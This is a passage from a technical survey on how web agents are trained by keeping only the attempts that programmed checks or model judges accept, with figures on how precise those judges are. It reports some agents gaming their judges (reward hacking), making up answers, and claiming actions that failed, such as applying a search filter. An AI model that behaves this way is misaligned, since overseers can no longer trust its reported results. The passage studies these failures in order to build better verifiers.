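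Liu, Guu and colleagues had already stored successful attempts on these pages in 2018 and trained a small neural network on them, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Their main difficulty was finding successes, since an untrained agent that clicks at random almost never completes a form. They used a few demonstrations to limit the kinds of click the agent would try at each step. On a task with up to 12 boxes to tick, this agent reached 84% success, while one trained by imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored zero. The second agent tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because that click appeared in every demonstration while the boxes varied. AutoWebGLM had less trouble finding successes because it already completed about four fifths of attempts on MiniWoB++ before filtering began.

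WebArena was harder to use because it has no task generator and its 812 tasks are the test set. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) produced the tasks in *WebArena* by filling in 241 templates, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one". To avoid training on the test set, Lai and colleagues wrote new queries by hand from these templates. The agent attempted each query 64 times, and they used handwritten rules to identify the successful attempts. This yielded about 240 trajectories with 2,000 steps in total.

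WebArena's own checks are examples of such rules. For a task that asks the agent to post a question about needing a car in New York, a program finds the newest post, checks that its address belongs to the "nyc" forum, and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the text. For a task that asks for information, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. If the wording could vary a lot, WebArena uses GPT-4 to decide whether the two mean the same, so the benchmark doesn't rely wholly on fixed rules. The checks examine the outcome and accept any route to it. An agent buying cereal would pass whether it sorted the list or read both pages. Such rules also make mistakes, but they can catch an agent that says it placed an order when it didn't.

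The 240 trajectories are hard to interpret because the paper does not state how many WebArena queries there were or what share of attempts succeeded. At 64 attempts each, four queries could have supplied them all. If the agent succeeded as often as on the test and the researchers kept every success, about 44 queries would have been enough. If they kept one success per query, they needed at least 240 queries and more than 15,000 attempts. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *AutoGLM*, a later project that included several of the same researchers, found that training a model to produce strictly formatted commands makes its samples monotonous, even when sampling randomness is increased. The 64 attempts at each query may therefore have included far fewer than 64 different approaches.

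Lai and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the agent on the MiniWoB++ successes and another on the WebArena successes. The WebArena copy needed very little training, since one pass over its data takes about 63 updates with batches of 32 steps.

The paper allows the success signal to come from a reward model instead of the environment. But both experiments used programmed checks, so the results are evidence only for filtering with such checks.

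### How much the filtered trajectories added

The researchers measured the share of tasks completed after each stage of training:

| Stage | MiniWoB++ | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.7% | 8.3% |
| After DPO | 80.8% | 8.5% |
| After rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 89.3% | 18.2% |

The WebArena result means that the model completed about 148 of the 812 tasks, up from about 69. Chance would rarely move the score by more than three or four points on that many tasks. The small model also scored higher than GPT-4 (14.4%), though the students whom Zhou and colleagues tested completed 78%. The score itself is now mainly of historical interest. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a similar pass-or-fail signal to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 8.5% to 44.8% on WebArena-Lite, a smaller selection of the tasks.

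On MiniWoB++, the final agent completed every attempt on 40 of the 56 tasks. It failed every attempt on one task, entering a time into a form, although another model in the same comparison scored 100% on it. This failure would be expected if the agent never succeeded at the task during sampling, but the paper doesn't report scores for individual tasks before filtering, so other explanations are possible.

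How much of the gain is due to the filter? The ablation has no control in which the agent trained on all its attempts, failures included. The mathematics offers a partial substitute. Because the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to 1, whatever the parameters,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid g)\big] = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau \mid g) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

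An agent that imitates a fair sample of its own unfiltered attempts therefore learns nothing, on average, from the first step of training. This is a good reason to give the filter much of the credit, but the experiment is still needed. Repeated passes over a small sample, or sampling with less randomness than the model's own probabilities imply, can make the agent's most common behavior even more common, which might raise the score even without a filter.

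There is also no comparison with training on demonstrations from the same websites. WebArena has no training set, so the filtered trajectories were the agent's first training data from these sites. The agent may have learned the sites' layout as much as how to plan tasks, and human demonstrations could also have taught it the layout. Liu, Qin and colleagues later trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 demonstrations, with no sampling, and it scored 22.4% on a 165-task version of WebArena. The models and tasks differ too much for a ranking, but imitation on the test sites can evidently reach a similar level. No one tested the last stage without DPO before it, so it is unclear whether DPO helped the agent find its successes.

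The overlap between training and test tasks is a more serious limitation. The WebArena queries used for training were new, but they came from the same templates as the test tasks and ran on the same websites. Zhou and colleagues observe that tasks from one template usually call for similar planning, so an agent that has practised "buy the cheapest cereal" may do well on "buy the cheapest coffee" without becoming better at shopping in general.

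They also give evidence that the overlap does not make the test trivial. GPT-4 completed every task in only four of the 61 templates they examined. One template asks the agent to fork (make personal copies of) code repositories, which takes a few clicks for a single repository but many repetitions for all of Facebook's. Still, the ablation measures how well the gain carries over to new instances of familiar kinds of task on familiar sites.

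Neither fine-tuned copy was tested on a website absent from its filtered data. The paper's test on unfamiliar sites, in AutoWebBench, used the agent before rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because AutoWebBench consists of recordings and has no live environment to sample from. That agent got 58.6% of steps right on unfamiliar English sites, compared with 64.8% on familiar ones. The four results that the paper lists for AutoWebGLM therefore come from three different sets of weights. Lai and colleagues did not measure whether fine-tuning on WebArena made the agent better or worse elsewhere. They present this stage as a way to specialise the agent in a particular domain, and their evidence supports that more modest aim.

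### Why the recipe could not move to live websites

The researchers stayed in test environments because of what they call network policy constraints on real websites, presumably the limits that sites place on automated traffic, such as an agent making 64 attempts at every task. Zhou and colleagues had built WebArena partly to avoid the same obstacles, since real sites use CAPTCHAs to block bots and change their content without notice.

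Repeated attempts also require a way to undo the effects of each one. WebArena comes with scripts that restore every site to its starting state. On a real shopping site, orders would remain in place, and items left in the cart by one attempt would change the task for the next.

The checks are even harder to transfer to other sites. For WebArena, annotators had to complete the tasks and inspect the site's state along the way, and three of the researchers wrote the programs. That much work is manageable for a few hundred tasks on sites that never change. On a live site, researchers can't access the database, and a reference answer such as the name of the cheapest cereal can become wrong when prices change. Liu, Qin and colleagues conclude that precise, task-specific rules suit agents with a limited set of tasks, while an open-world agent needs a reward model that can judge many kinds of tasks.

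AutoGLM divides the agent into two parts. One decides what to do and describes the element to click in words, and the other finds that element on the screen. AutoGLM trains the planning part with WebRL, an online reinforcement learning method that generates new tasks from failed ones and uses a trained reward model to judge the attempts. The agent completed 55.2% of the 165-task version of WebArena. It also scored 96.2% on 200 booking requests on the live restaurant site OpenTable, as judged by people, although it had also trained on that site. Version 2.0 followed in 2025, and the AutoGLM team says it learned in thousands of virtual environments at once. In December of that year, Liu, Qin and colleagues released the weights of a 9-billion-parameter version for phones.

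## Letting a model judge which trajectories to keep

Researchers don't have access to a live website's database or to reference answers that stay correct, so the agent's trajectory is usually the only evidence of whether it succeeded. A checking program would also need separate rules for finding information on each site, because sites lay out their pages differently.

Training needs too many verdicts for people to read every trajectory, so researchers have another model judge them. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needed 43,200 verdicts for a typical training run on live sites. At two minutes each, they would take one person about 36 working weeks.

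### Prompted judges and outcome reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives the task, some or all of the trajectory, and an instruction to decide whether the agent succeeded. It usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Researchers don't train it for judging, and they can change its standards by editing the instruction.

An outcome reward model does the same job, but researchers have trained it on trajectories already labelled as successes or failures. The one that Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, trained receives the task, the list of the agent's actions and the HTML of the last page. It answers "YES" or "NO", and a program compares the probabilities it gives to the two words:

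$$\hat R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_\phi(\text{YES} \mid g, a_{0:T-1}, o_T) > p_\phi(\text{NO} \mid g, a_{0:T-1}, o_T) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $a_{0:T-1}$ for the actions and $o_T$ for the last page. The filter uses the verdict $\hat R(\tau)$ in place of true success, $R(\tau)$. A designer who wants fewer false acceptances could require a higher probability for "YES", such as at least 0.9.

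Suppose a judge of either kind receives the last page and the list of actions from each attempt at the cereal errand:

| Attempt | Last page | Actions | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the oat flakes | Confirmation of an order for oat flakes | Sorted by price, paid | Accept |
| Stopped at the cart | Cart containing oat flakes | Sorted by price, never placed the order | Reject |
| Bought the wrong box | Confirmation of an order for another cereal | Never sorted, never opened the second page, paid | Reject |

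The second attempt is fairly easy to judge. A prompted judge might write that the page is a shopping cart with no order number, and return "failure". An outcome reward model might give 0.05 to "YES" and 0.95 to "NO". The third attempt is harder because its last page looks as good as the first attempt's, so the judge has to detect that a click is missing from the list.

Showing the judge every page would help, since the list of cereals probably linked to a second page that the agent never opened. But the HTML of several pages would not fit into the model's input, so Qi and colleagues keep only the final page's. Yang and colleagues give their judge the final answer, recent screenshots, and a text history of the actions and their effects.

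### An early test on websites and phones

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares two designs for a prompted judge. In the end-to-end design, GPT-4V, a model that can read images, receives the task, the actions and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict. In the modular design, one model describes the screenshot in words, and a text-only model reasons about the description to reach a verdict. The modular design can run on open models, which makes it cheaper, and a person can read the description to see where a wrong verdict came from.

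A description may omit the one detail that matters, such as an order number. Open models at the time described screenshots poorly, so the researchers had GPT-4V describe screenshots, corrected or removed the faulty descriptions by hand, and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen-VL-chat, on the resulting 1,263. They also gave the model the text that character-recognition software had found on the screen. They did not tell it the task, because when it knew the task, it tended to describe things that the task called for but the page did not contain.

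They measured how often each judge agreed with a reference verdict. On WebArena, the verdict came from the benchmark's own checks. On Android, people judged attempts at 120 tasks by three agents and by humans.

| Judge | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, end to end | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Descriptions, then GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Descriptions, then Mixtral (an open model) | 74.4% | 92.9% |
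| Qwen-VL-chat, end to end | 68.0% | 70.2% |

Pan and colleagues summarise the range as 74.4% to 92.9%, which leaves out the weakest judge. The WebArena figures are also less impressive than they look, because the agent being judged succeeded on only 15.6% of the tasks. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the benchmark about 84% of the time, more often than any of the four, but would be useless as a filter. Training depends on precision, the share of accepted trajectories that truly succeeded, which an overall agreement rate can hide.

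Faulty reasoning caused about half of the errors that the researchers examined from the judges based on GPT-4 and GPT-4V. Ambiguous tasks or success criteria caused another 30%, while misread screenshots and missing details caused only 5% to 10%. The judges also gave incorrect reasons for about 10% of their correct verdicts.

Human demonstrations needed a judge too. About 36% of the Android demonstrations the researchers reviewed had failed, often because the person stopped early or did the wrong task.

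The researchers then used a judge to filter training data for iPhone apps, where demonstrations were scarce and no benchmark existed. Their agent, CogAgent, had learned mainly from web and Android demonstrations. The researchers wrote 132 tasks for the phone's built-in apps, set aside 52 for testing, and sampled 737 trajectories on the other 80. The judge, which used Mixtral, read each full trajectory and decided whether each step completed the task, made progress or contributed nothing. The agent trained only on steps of the first two kinds. Unlike the usual filter, this one can keep a good step from a failed attempt and drop a useless step from a successful one. People agreed with the judge on 43 of 50 randomly chosen steps.

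They repeated the experiment on Android with a different agent, using 560 training tasks and 96 test tasks, and averaged the results of three training runs. In both experiments, they also trained a copy of the agent on all of its attempts without filtering them.

| Agent | iPhone, 52 test tasks | Android, 96 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 (15%) | 15 (16%) |
| Trained on all its attempts | 11 (21%) | 18.9 (20%) |
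| Trained on filtered steps | 14 (27%) | 26.0 (27%) |

The 75% relative improvement reported for the iPhone is a rise from 8 tasks to 14. Half of that rise also appeared without the filter, and with so few tasks the remaining difference of three could easily be luck. The Android result is stronger because the filter accounts for about 7 of the 11 additional tasks and the results varied little between training runs. The comparison without the filter is a control that the AutoWebGLM experiments lacked, and it suggests that filtering supplies most of the gain but not all.

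### Filtering out attempts where the agent gave up

Another filter takes much less compute and uses only what the agent wrote while it worked. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) had the open model Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat attempt each of WebArena's 812 tasks once. They dropped every trajectory in which the model wrote that the task was "impossible" or that it "cannot" make progress, gave an empty or "N/A" answer, produced an invalid command or ran into an error. All three cereal attempts would pass this filter. They call the method self-critique, although they never ask the model to grade its work.

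The filter kept 58 trajectories. The researchers used WebArena's checks afterwards and found that about 43% of these had succeeded, compared with 7% of all attempts, but 33 of the 58 training examples were still failures. The filter agreed with the checks 91.9% of the time, because nearly all attempts failed and it rejected nearly all of them.

It also threw away 33 of the 58 true successes. Some of these were probably on impossible tasks, where "N/A" is the right answer. An agent that always answers "N/A" scores 4.7% on WebArena.

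Training on the kept trajectories raised the model's score from 7.1% to 8.9%. The researchers also had the model invent new tasks, together with imaginary web pages and the right actions to take on them. Adding these examples to the training data raised the score to 9.4%, or 18 more tasks than before training. Training on the invented examples alone lowered the score from 7.1% to 6.2%. The gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them. They were also measured on the same 812 tasks that supplied the training data, so they are not evidence that the agent improved on new tasks.

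A second round did not help. The filter kept 131 trajectories, but only a quarter of them had succeeded, and the score was 8.4%. One possible explanation is that the first round trained the model on attempts in which it never gave up, so it learned not to report failure, and the filter had fewer such reports to use in rejecting failed attempts.

### Several rounds with GPT-4o as the judge

*OpenWebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a separate, stronger model as the judge. Its 8-billion-parameter agent worked on 48 popular live websites and took both a screenshot and the accessibility tree as input. The researchers first trained it to imitate 1,165 trajectories from GPT-4o, which included some failures because they had removed only the unfinished ones.

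The researchers then ran three rounds of rejection sampling. In each round, a model wrote ten new tasks per website, and the agent attempted each task up to five times, stopping once GPT-4o accepted an attempt. The researchers mixed the accepted trajectories with the original GPT-4o data and continued training.

| | After imitation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted trajectories used | – | 152 | 205 | 207 |
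| WebVoyager, 643 tasks on familiar sites | 19.9% | 22.6% | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Mind2Web, 112 tasks on familiar sites | 6.3% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Mind2Web, 106 tasks on unfamiliar sites | 6.6% | 7.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The agent clearly improved on the websites where it had practised. On unfamiliar sites, the gain was only four tasks, from 7 to 11. GPT-4o also graded these tests, so some of the improvement may come from the agent learning what GPT-4o accepts.

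In the sampling records, the agent also became more likely to end an attempt with an answer. It answered in 74.6% of first attempts in the first round and 91.5% in the third, while the share of first attempts that GPT-4o accepted rose from 10.4% to 18.8%. The share that ended in a rejected answer therefore rose from about 64% to 73%. He et al. report that the agent often made up answers that appeared nowhere on the pages it had visited. When asked for a five-star cookie recipe that takes less than an hour, it offered one with 4.5 stars that takes 70 minutes.

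They suspect the filter contributed to this. As the agent learned to finish familiar tasks in fewer steps, the accepted trajectories became shorter, and training on them may have taught the agent to stop searching too soon.

### One task on each of 150,000 websites

*Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) introduces InSTA, a pipeline in which models propose tasks, attempt them and judge the results. Its purpose is to provide far more variety than forty-eight websites can.

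Trabucco and colleagues started from the million highest-ranked sites in a public crawl of the web and gave each site's address to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The model wrote a short task for the site, or returned "N/A" if the site looked harmful, required an account or was not meant for human visitors. This left about 150,000 sites. The instructions also ruled out any task that would change something on the web. For example, a task could be to find the price of the cheapest cereal, but not to buy it. This prevents unwanted orders, but it also means the training data contain no purchases or bookings.

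The same Llama model attempted the tasks, working from pages converted to text, and also served as the judge. As the judge it receives the task, the actions and the last page, and returns an estimate $r$ between 0 and 1 of the probability that the agent succeeded. The researchers define its confidence as

$$\text{conf} = 2\,\lvert r - \tfrac{1}{2} \rvert$$

so an estimate of 0.5 has a confidence of 0, and an estimate of exactly 0 or 1 has a confidence of 1. On a sample of 100 websites, the judge agreed with people 81.7% of the time. Among verdicts with a confidence of 1, agreement rose to 93.1%, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.82.

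These three figures determine the share $p$ of confidently judged trajectories that truly succeeded. The judge wrongly rejected $0.18p$ and wrongly accepted about $0.12p$. Together these errors make up 6.9% of the total, so $p$ is about 23%. Keeping only the confident acceptances raises the share of true successes from about 23% to 87%, a far better result than Patel and colleagues got from their filter.

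In the full run, the judge gave 16.7% of the attempts, or about 25,000, a success estimate of exactly 1. The researchers also required full confidence that the agent had been on the right track, at least three actions, and no server errors, CAPTCHAs or blocked pages. This left 7,463 trajectories. If the precision of 0.87 still held, nearly 1,000 of them would be failures, though the extra conditions may have lowered that number.

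Some of the figures in the paper's abstract come from stronger models than Llama, which produced the data. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified harmful sites with 97% accuracy, and people could complete 89% of the tasks it proposed. For Llama, the figures were 85% and 75%, so perhaps a quarter of the tasks in the full run were impossible. Only 54% of the tasks people wrote for the same sites were feasible, mainly because the writers did not know the more obscure sites.

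Trabucco and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of these trajectories and human demonstrations. They measured step accuracy, the share of steps on which an agent chooses the recorded action. With only 32 human-demonstrated actions, adding the pipeline's data raised step accuracy on Mind2Web by a relative 89.5%. With 256 actions the gain shrank to 12.1%, and with all the human data it disappeared.

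On 500 held-out trajectories from the pipeline, agents trained on the mixture had about two and a half times the step accuracy of agents trained on human data alone. But the Llama agent produced those trajectories and the same filter selected them, so the test favours agents that have learned to act like Llama. Step accuracy also does not show whether an agent finishes its tasks.

A revised version of the paper, *InSTA*, measures how often agents finish their tasks. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the pipeline's data succeeded 56.9% of the time, more often than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that had collected the data. The small model could do better because it learned only from attempts that the judge had accepted, while the large one received no such training. According to *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the small model scored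 11.5% before training. The same large Qwen model judged these results, but three other models also ranked the trained agent far above the untrained one.

Other projects have since reused the InSTA tasks. *Weblica* (2026) sampled several attempts at each task from a 32-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4o to judge them from the actions and screenshots. GPT-4o accepted 51,700 trajectories. In a comparison with human verdicts, it agreed 88% of the time.

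### Is judging easier than doing?

He et al. defend their use of GPT-4o by arguing that assessing a trajectory is much easier than producing a correct one. This is plausible because an agent has to make a long series of decisions, and one mistake can spoil the attempt, whereas the judge makes a single decision with the result in front of it. Judging is also cheaper, since GPT-4o needs one call to assess a trajectory but one call per step to do the task itself.

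The fairest test compares the same model as agent and as judge. In the InSTA pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B completed about 17% of the tasks by its own estimate, but when it was confident that a trajectory had succeeded, it was right 87% of the time. This supports the argument that judging a task is easier than doing it, at least for looking up information on ordinary websites. The WebArena results of Pan and colleagues are less convincing because their judges agreed with the benchmark less often than a judge that rejected every trajectory would have.

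How much easier it is to judge a trajectory than to produce one depends on the task. If the agent was asked to find a cereal for under three dollars, the judge can check its answer from the product page. To confirm that a cereal is the cheapest of forty, the judge also needs to know that the other 39 cost more. The trajectory contains that evidence if the agent sorted the list by price. If the agent never opened the second page of an unsorted list, the judge could confirm the answer only by searching the shop itself.

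A careful judge can still reject the attempt because the agent did not look everywhere. It would also reject an agent that picked the right box by luck, but this does little harm to training because a lucky guess is a poor example to imitate. The greater danger is a judge that accepts the order confirmation as proof of success.

### Writing the task after the attempt

Another approach, used in *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), is to have a model explore a website without a set task and then write an instruction that fits what it did. The attempt that bought the wrong cereal would fail the original errand, but it is a good demonstration of "buy the cheapest cereal on the first page".

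Most random exploration accomplishes nothing worth describing. One method stops such explorations early, relying on the fact that complicated instructions usually consist of simpler ones. As an exploration proceeds, a model tries to describe the part completed so far as a meaningful subtask. If it can't, the exploration ends there.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 10,000 of these demonstrations scored over 16% on WebArena and 35% on WebVoyager, up from about 1% and 4%. Relabelling suits an agent that starts at 1%, because it would rarely succeed at tasks set in advance. But the training tasks are whatever the exploring model did, which may differ from what users want. The method also still relies on a model's judgement to describe the trajectories, and a wrong description teaches the agent the wrong actions for an instruction.

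### Training a reward model instead of prompting one

WebRL trained its agent on WebArena's self-hosted sites but still needed a reward model, because the benchmark's programs can't check whether the agent completed the new tasks that WebRL generates.

Training a judge model requires trajectories with known outcomes. Existing checks can label attempts at benchmark tasks, but on live sites the labels have to come from people or a prompted judge. Yang and colleagues normally used GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge, at a cost of about $545 per training run. To replace it, they collected 12,500 trajectories from their agents' training, along with GPT-4.1's verdicts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the verdicts and the reasons given for them.

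At the same price of about 1.3 cents per verdict, the 12,500 labels would cost roughly $160. The smaller judge could therefore save that much within the first run, although training and running it also take computing time. Researchers can also keep their own judge unchanged between experiments, whereas a company may change its commercial model.

The trained judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new trajectories, more often than GPT-4o did. Agents trained with either judge performed almost identically, averaging 68.3% and 68.4% over three tests on live websites. When the judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model without this training, the agent's training reward rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate on the test was much lower. The agent had learned to satisfy the judge without doing the tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. A judge that is adequate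 for an agent's ordinary attempts may therefore fail once the agent trains on its judgments.

The 89.8% measures agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people, and a model trained on another judge's verdicts can learn that judge's mistakes. If GPT-4.1 agrees with people 88% of the time, the rate *Weblica* reports for GPT-4o, the smaller judge could agree with people anywhere from about 78% to 98% of the time, depending on whether its disagreements with GPT-4.1 add mistakes or correct them.

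A trained reward model is also harder to adapt. If a prompted judge keeps accepting orders for the wrong cereal, researchers can add a sentence telling it to check that the agent compared every price. To correct a trained model, they may have to label new trajectories and retrain it. They may have to do this anyway as the agent improves, because the agent's mistakes will start to differ from those in the labelled data. Yang and colleagues drew their 500 test trajectories from different stages of training, so their agreement figure covers at least the changes during their own runs.

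## How often judges are wrong, and why success is hard to judge

A judge can accept an attempt that failed or reject one that succeeded. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, 200 of them succeed, and a judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly failed | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Precision, the share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded, is 160 out of 240, or 67%. Recall, the share of true successes that the judge accepts, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of failures that it accepts, is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The judge is right about 88% of all attempts, but a third of the attempts it accepts are failures.

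Precision matters most for filtering because only accepted attempts become training data. Researchers can replace the 40 successes the judge rejected by sampling more attempts, but the 80 failures it accepted go into the training set.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base success rate $s$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r s}{r s + f(1-s)}$$

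If the same judge examined 1,000 attempts at harder tasks, where the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, it would accept 40 successes and 95 failures. Its precision would fall to 30% even though its recall and false positive rate had not changed. Precision measured with one agent and one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to precision with a different agent or different tasks.

### Twelve judges against expert labels

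To measure judges properly, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from four models working on 351 tasks. The tasks came from five benchmarks, including WebArena, a version of it that requires looking at images (VisualWebArena), and two sets of office tasks (WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++). Six researchers who study web agents labelled each trajectory as a success or a failure. The team then compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and with the benchmarks' own handwritten rules. Some of the results were:

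| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the last accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the last screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Pan and colleagues' end-to-end design, with GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, given the last accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| The judge from *NNetNav* | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Handwritten rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. GPT-4o wrongly accepted only about 13% of failed trajectories, but roughly three quarters of all trajectories had failed, so many of those it accepted were failures. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena's simple tasks and 63.0% on the longer tasks in WorkArena++.

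The rules were more precise but rejected almost half of the true successes. For example, one WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the park's name, so it rejects a full sentence saying that the park is Acadia National Park. To collect 100 true successes, a filter using the rules would need about 179 successful attempts and would also accept 19 failures. GPT-4o would need only 120 successful attempts but would accept 43 failures. When more attempts are easy to collect, the rules are the better filter.

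The low recall of the rules also casts doubt on the earlier test by Pan and colleagues, who measured their judges against WebArena's checks. They probably counted some correct acceptances as mistakes.

### Four kinds of mistake

Lù and colleagues also read wrong verdicts from GPT-4o and described four common kinds. One example closely resembles the cereal errand. The task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found a box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart, told the user it had found the cheapest one, and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal, although the agent hadn't claimed to.

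The list of actions showed that no order had been placed, so the judge had the evidence it needed, but it missed the word "buy" in the instruction. The equivalent attempt at the oat flakes task looks easy to judge, but this example suggests that judges can get even easy cases wrong.

A judge that can't see the page may also miss that the agent misread it. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge had no screenshot and accepted the agent's description.

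The agent's reasoning sometimes misrepresents what it did. On one office task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and accepted the attempt.

The last kind concerns what an action means. An agent had to report the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. It found the time but used the command for declaring a task impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and accepted the attempt, even though the user would have received no answer.

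### Newer judges are stricter

Judges have improved since then. In November 2026, Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer models on 292 of the same trajectories, about 32% of which had succeeded:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% |

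These figures imply that Opus 5.5 accepted 50 of the 92 successes and 6 of the 200 failures. The comparison with 2025 is loose because the newer judges received a different selection of trajectories and no screenshots. They had only the agent's actions, its shortened reasoning, and part of the last page as text.

A judge can achieve higher precision by judging better or by accepting only cases it is more certain about. The same test helps separate these explanations because it included Kev-4B, a small model that gives a probability of success without writing out its reasoning. When Kev-4B accepted everything it rated above 0.5, its precision was 65.3% and its recall 88.0%, similar to the judges of 2025. At a threshold high enough to match the precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B's recall fell to 29.3%, less than half of GPT-5.6's.

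AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so it compares judges without fixing a threshold. Opus 5.5 scored 0.933 and Kev-4B 0.887, so Opus is better at telling successes from failures. Haiku 5.5 scored 0.874, no better than Kev-4B, which suggests that Haiku's high precision comes only from strictness.

### The hardest cases

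A larger test, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), covers computers and phones as well as websites. It had 27 models judge 1,019 new trajectories, 440 of them successes and 579 failures. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The judges received the agent's full reasoning and actions, along with the last five screenshots. The test also includes a hard subset of 284 trajectories, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on, selected so that 70% were failures.

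The table gives results for four of the models. The precision figures follow from the reported rates and the numbers of successes and failures.

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Precision on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 86% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 88% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 70% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.8% | 40.1% | 65% | 32% |

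Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%. On the hard subset its accuracy fell to 69.7%, which a judge could match by rejecting every trajectory. Half of the hard trajectories it accepted were failures. In ordinary use, a smaller share of trajectories would be this hard, but the hard subset contains the convincing failures that a filter most needs to catch.

Qwen3-VL-8B accepted every hard success and about 92% of the hard failures. Yang and colleagues' agent learned to get this same judge's approval without doing its tasks. When a judge accepts failures almost as often as successes, an agent gets little extra reward for finishing a task.

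Most of the 27 models accepted failures more often than they rejected successes. Together they did so about three times as often, and in two thirds of all their errors they accepted an unfinished task.

More reasoning and majority voting help judges only a little. More reasoning improved the weakest model tested by 2.8 percentage points and the strongest by 0.4. A majority vote among three of the best judges scored about one point higher than the best single judge, because the judges tend to fail on the same trajectories. For 99% of trajectories, at least one model gave the right verdict, but nobody can know in advance which one. Rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts.

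### Why a stronger model rejects more successes

Replacing the model inside a judge often reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, replaced the model in two widely used judges but kept their prompts and their choice of screenshots. On 140 trajectories labelled by experts, moving the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate from 45% to 10% but raised the share of successes it wrongly rejected from 24% to 44%. Moving WebJudge from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate from 22% to 7% but raised that share from 33% to 57%.

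A likely explanation is that a stronger model detects more discrepancies, and the prompt doesn't specify which ones matter. While building their own verifier, Rosset and colleagues found that it failed trajectories over minor details. In one, the agent had inferred that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, and the verifier marked this as unsubstantiated. In another, the agent had not distinguished an apartment from a rental unit. The same attention to detail helps a verifier catch real errors, such as a wrong product. Some successful trajectories also end on a screen that doesn't confirm the success, so a cautious judge may reject them.

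A stricter judge can sometimes reject many more failures while losing few additional successes. In *OSReward*, Opus 4.8's acceptance rate was about 6 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's for successes and about 20 points lower for failures.

For filtering, higher precision is usually worth the lower recall. The WebVoyager judge's error rates imply that its precision rose from about 70% to 89%. Its recall fell from 76% to 56%, so a team would need about a third more attempts to collect the same number of successes. However, the judge is more likely to reject some kinds of success than others. Sun and colleagues sorted wrong rejections into three categories, two of which were successes by an unexpected route and successes with detours. A strict filter may therefore remove some examples of the agent recovering from a mistake, which are among the most useful for long tasks.

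### Five sources of difficulty

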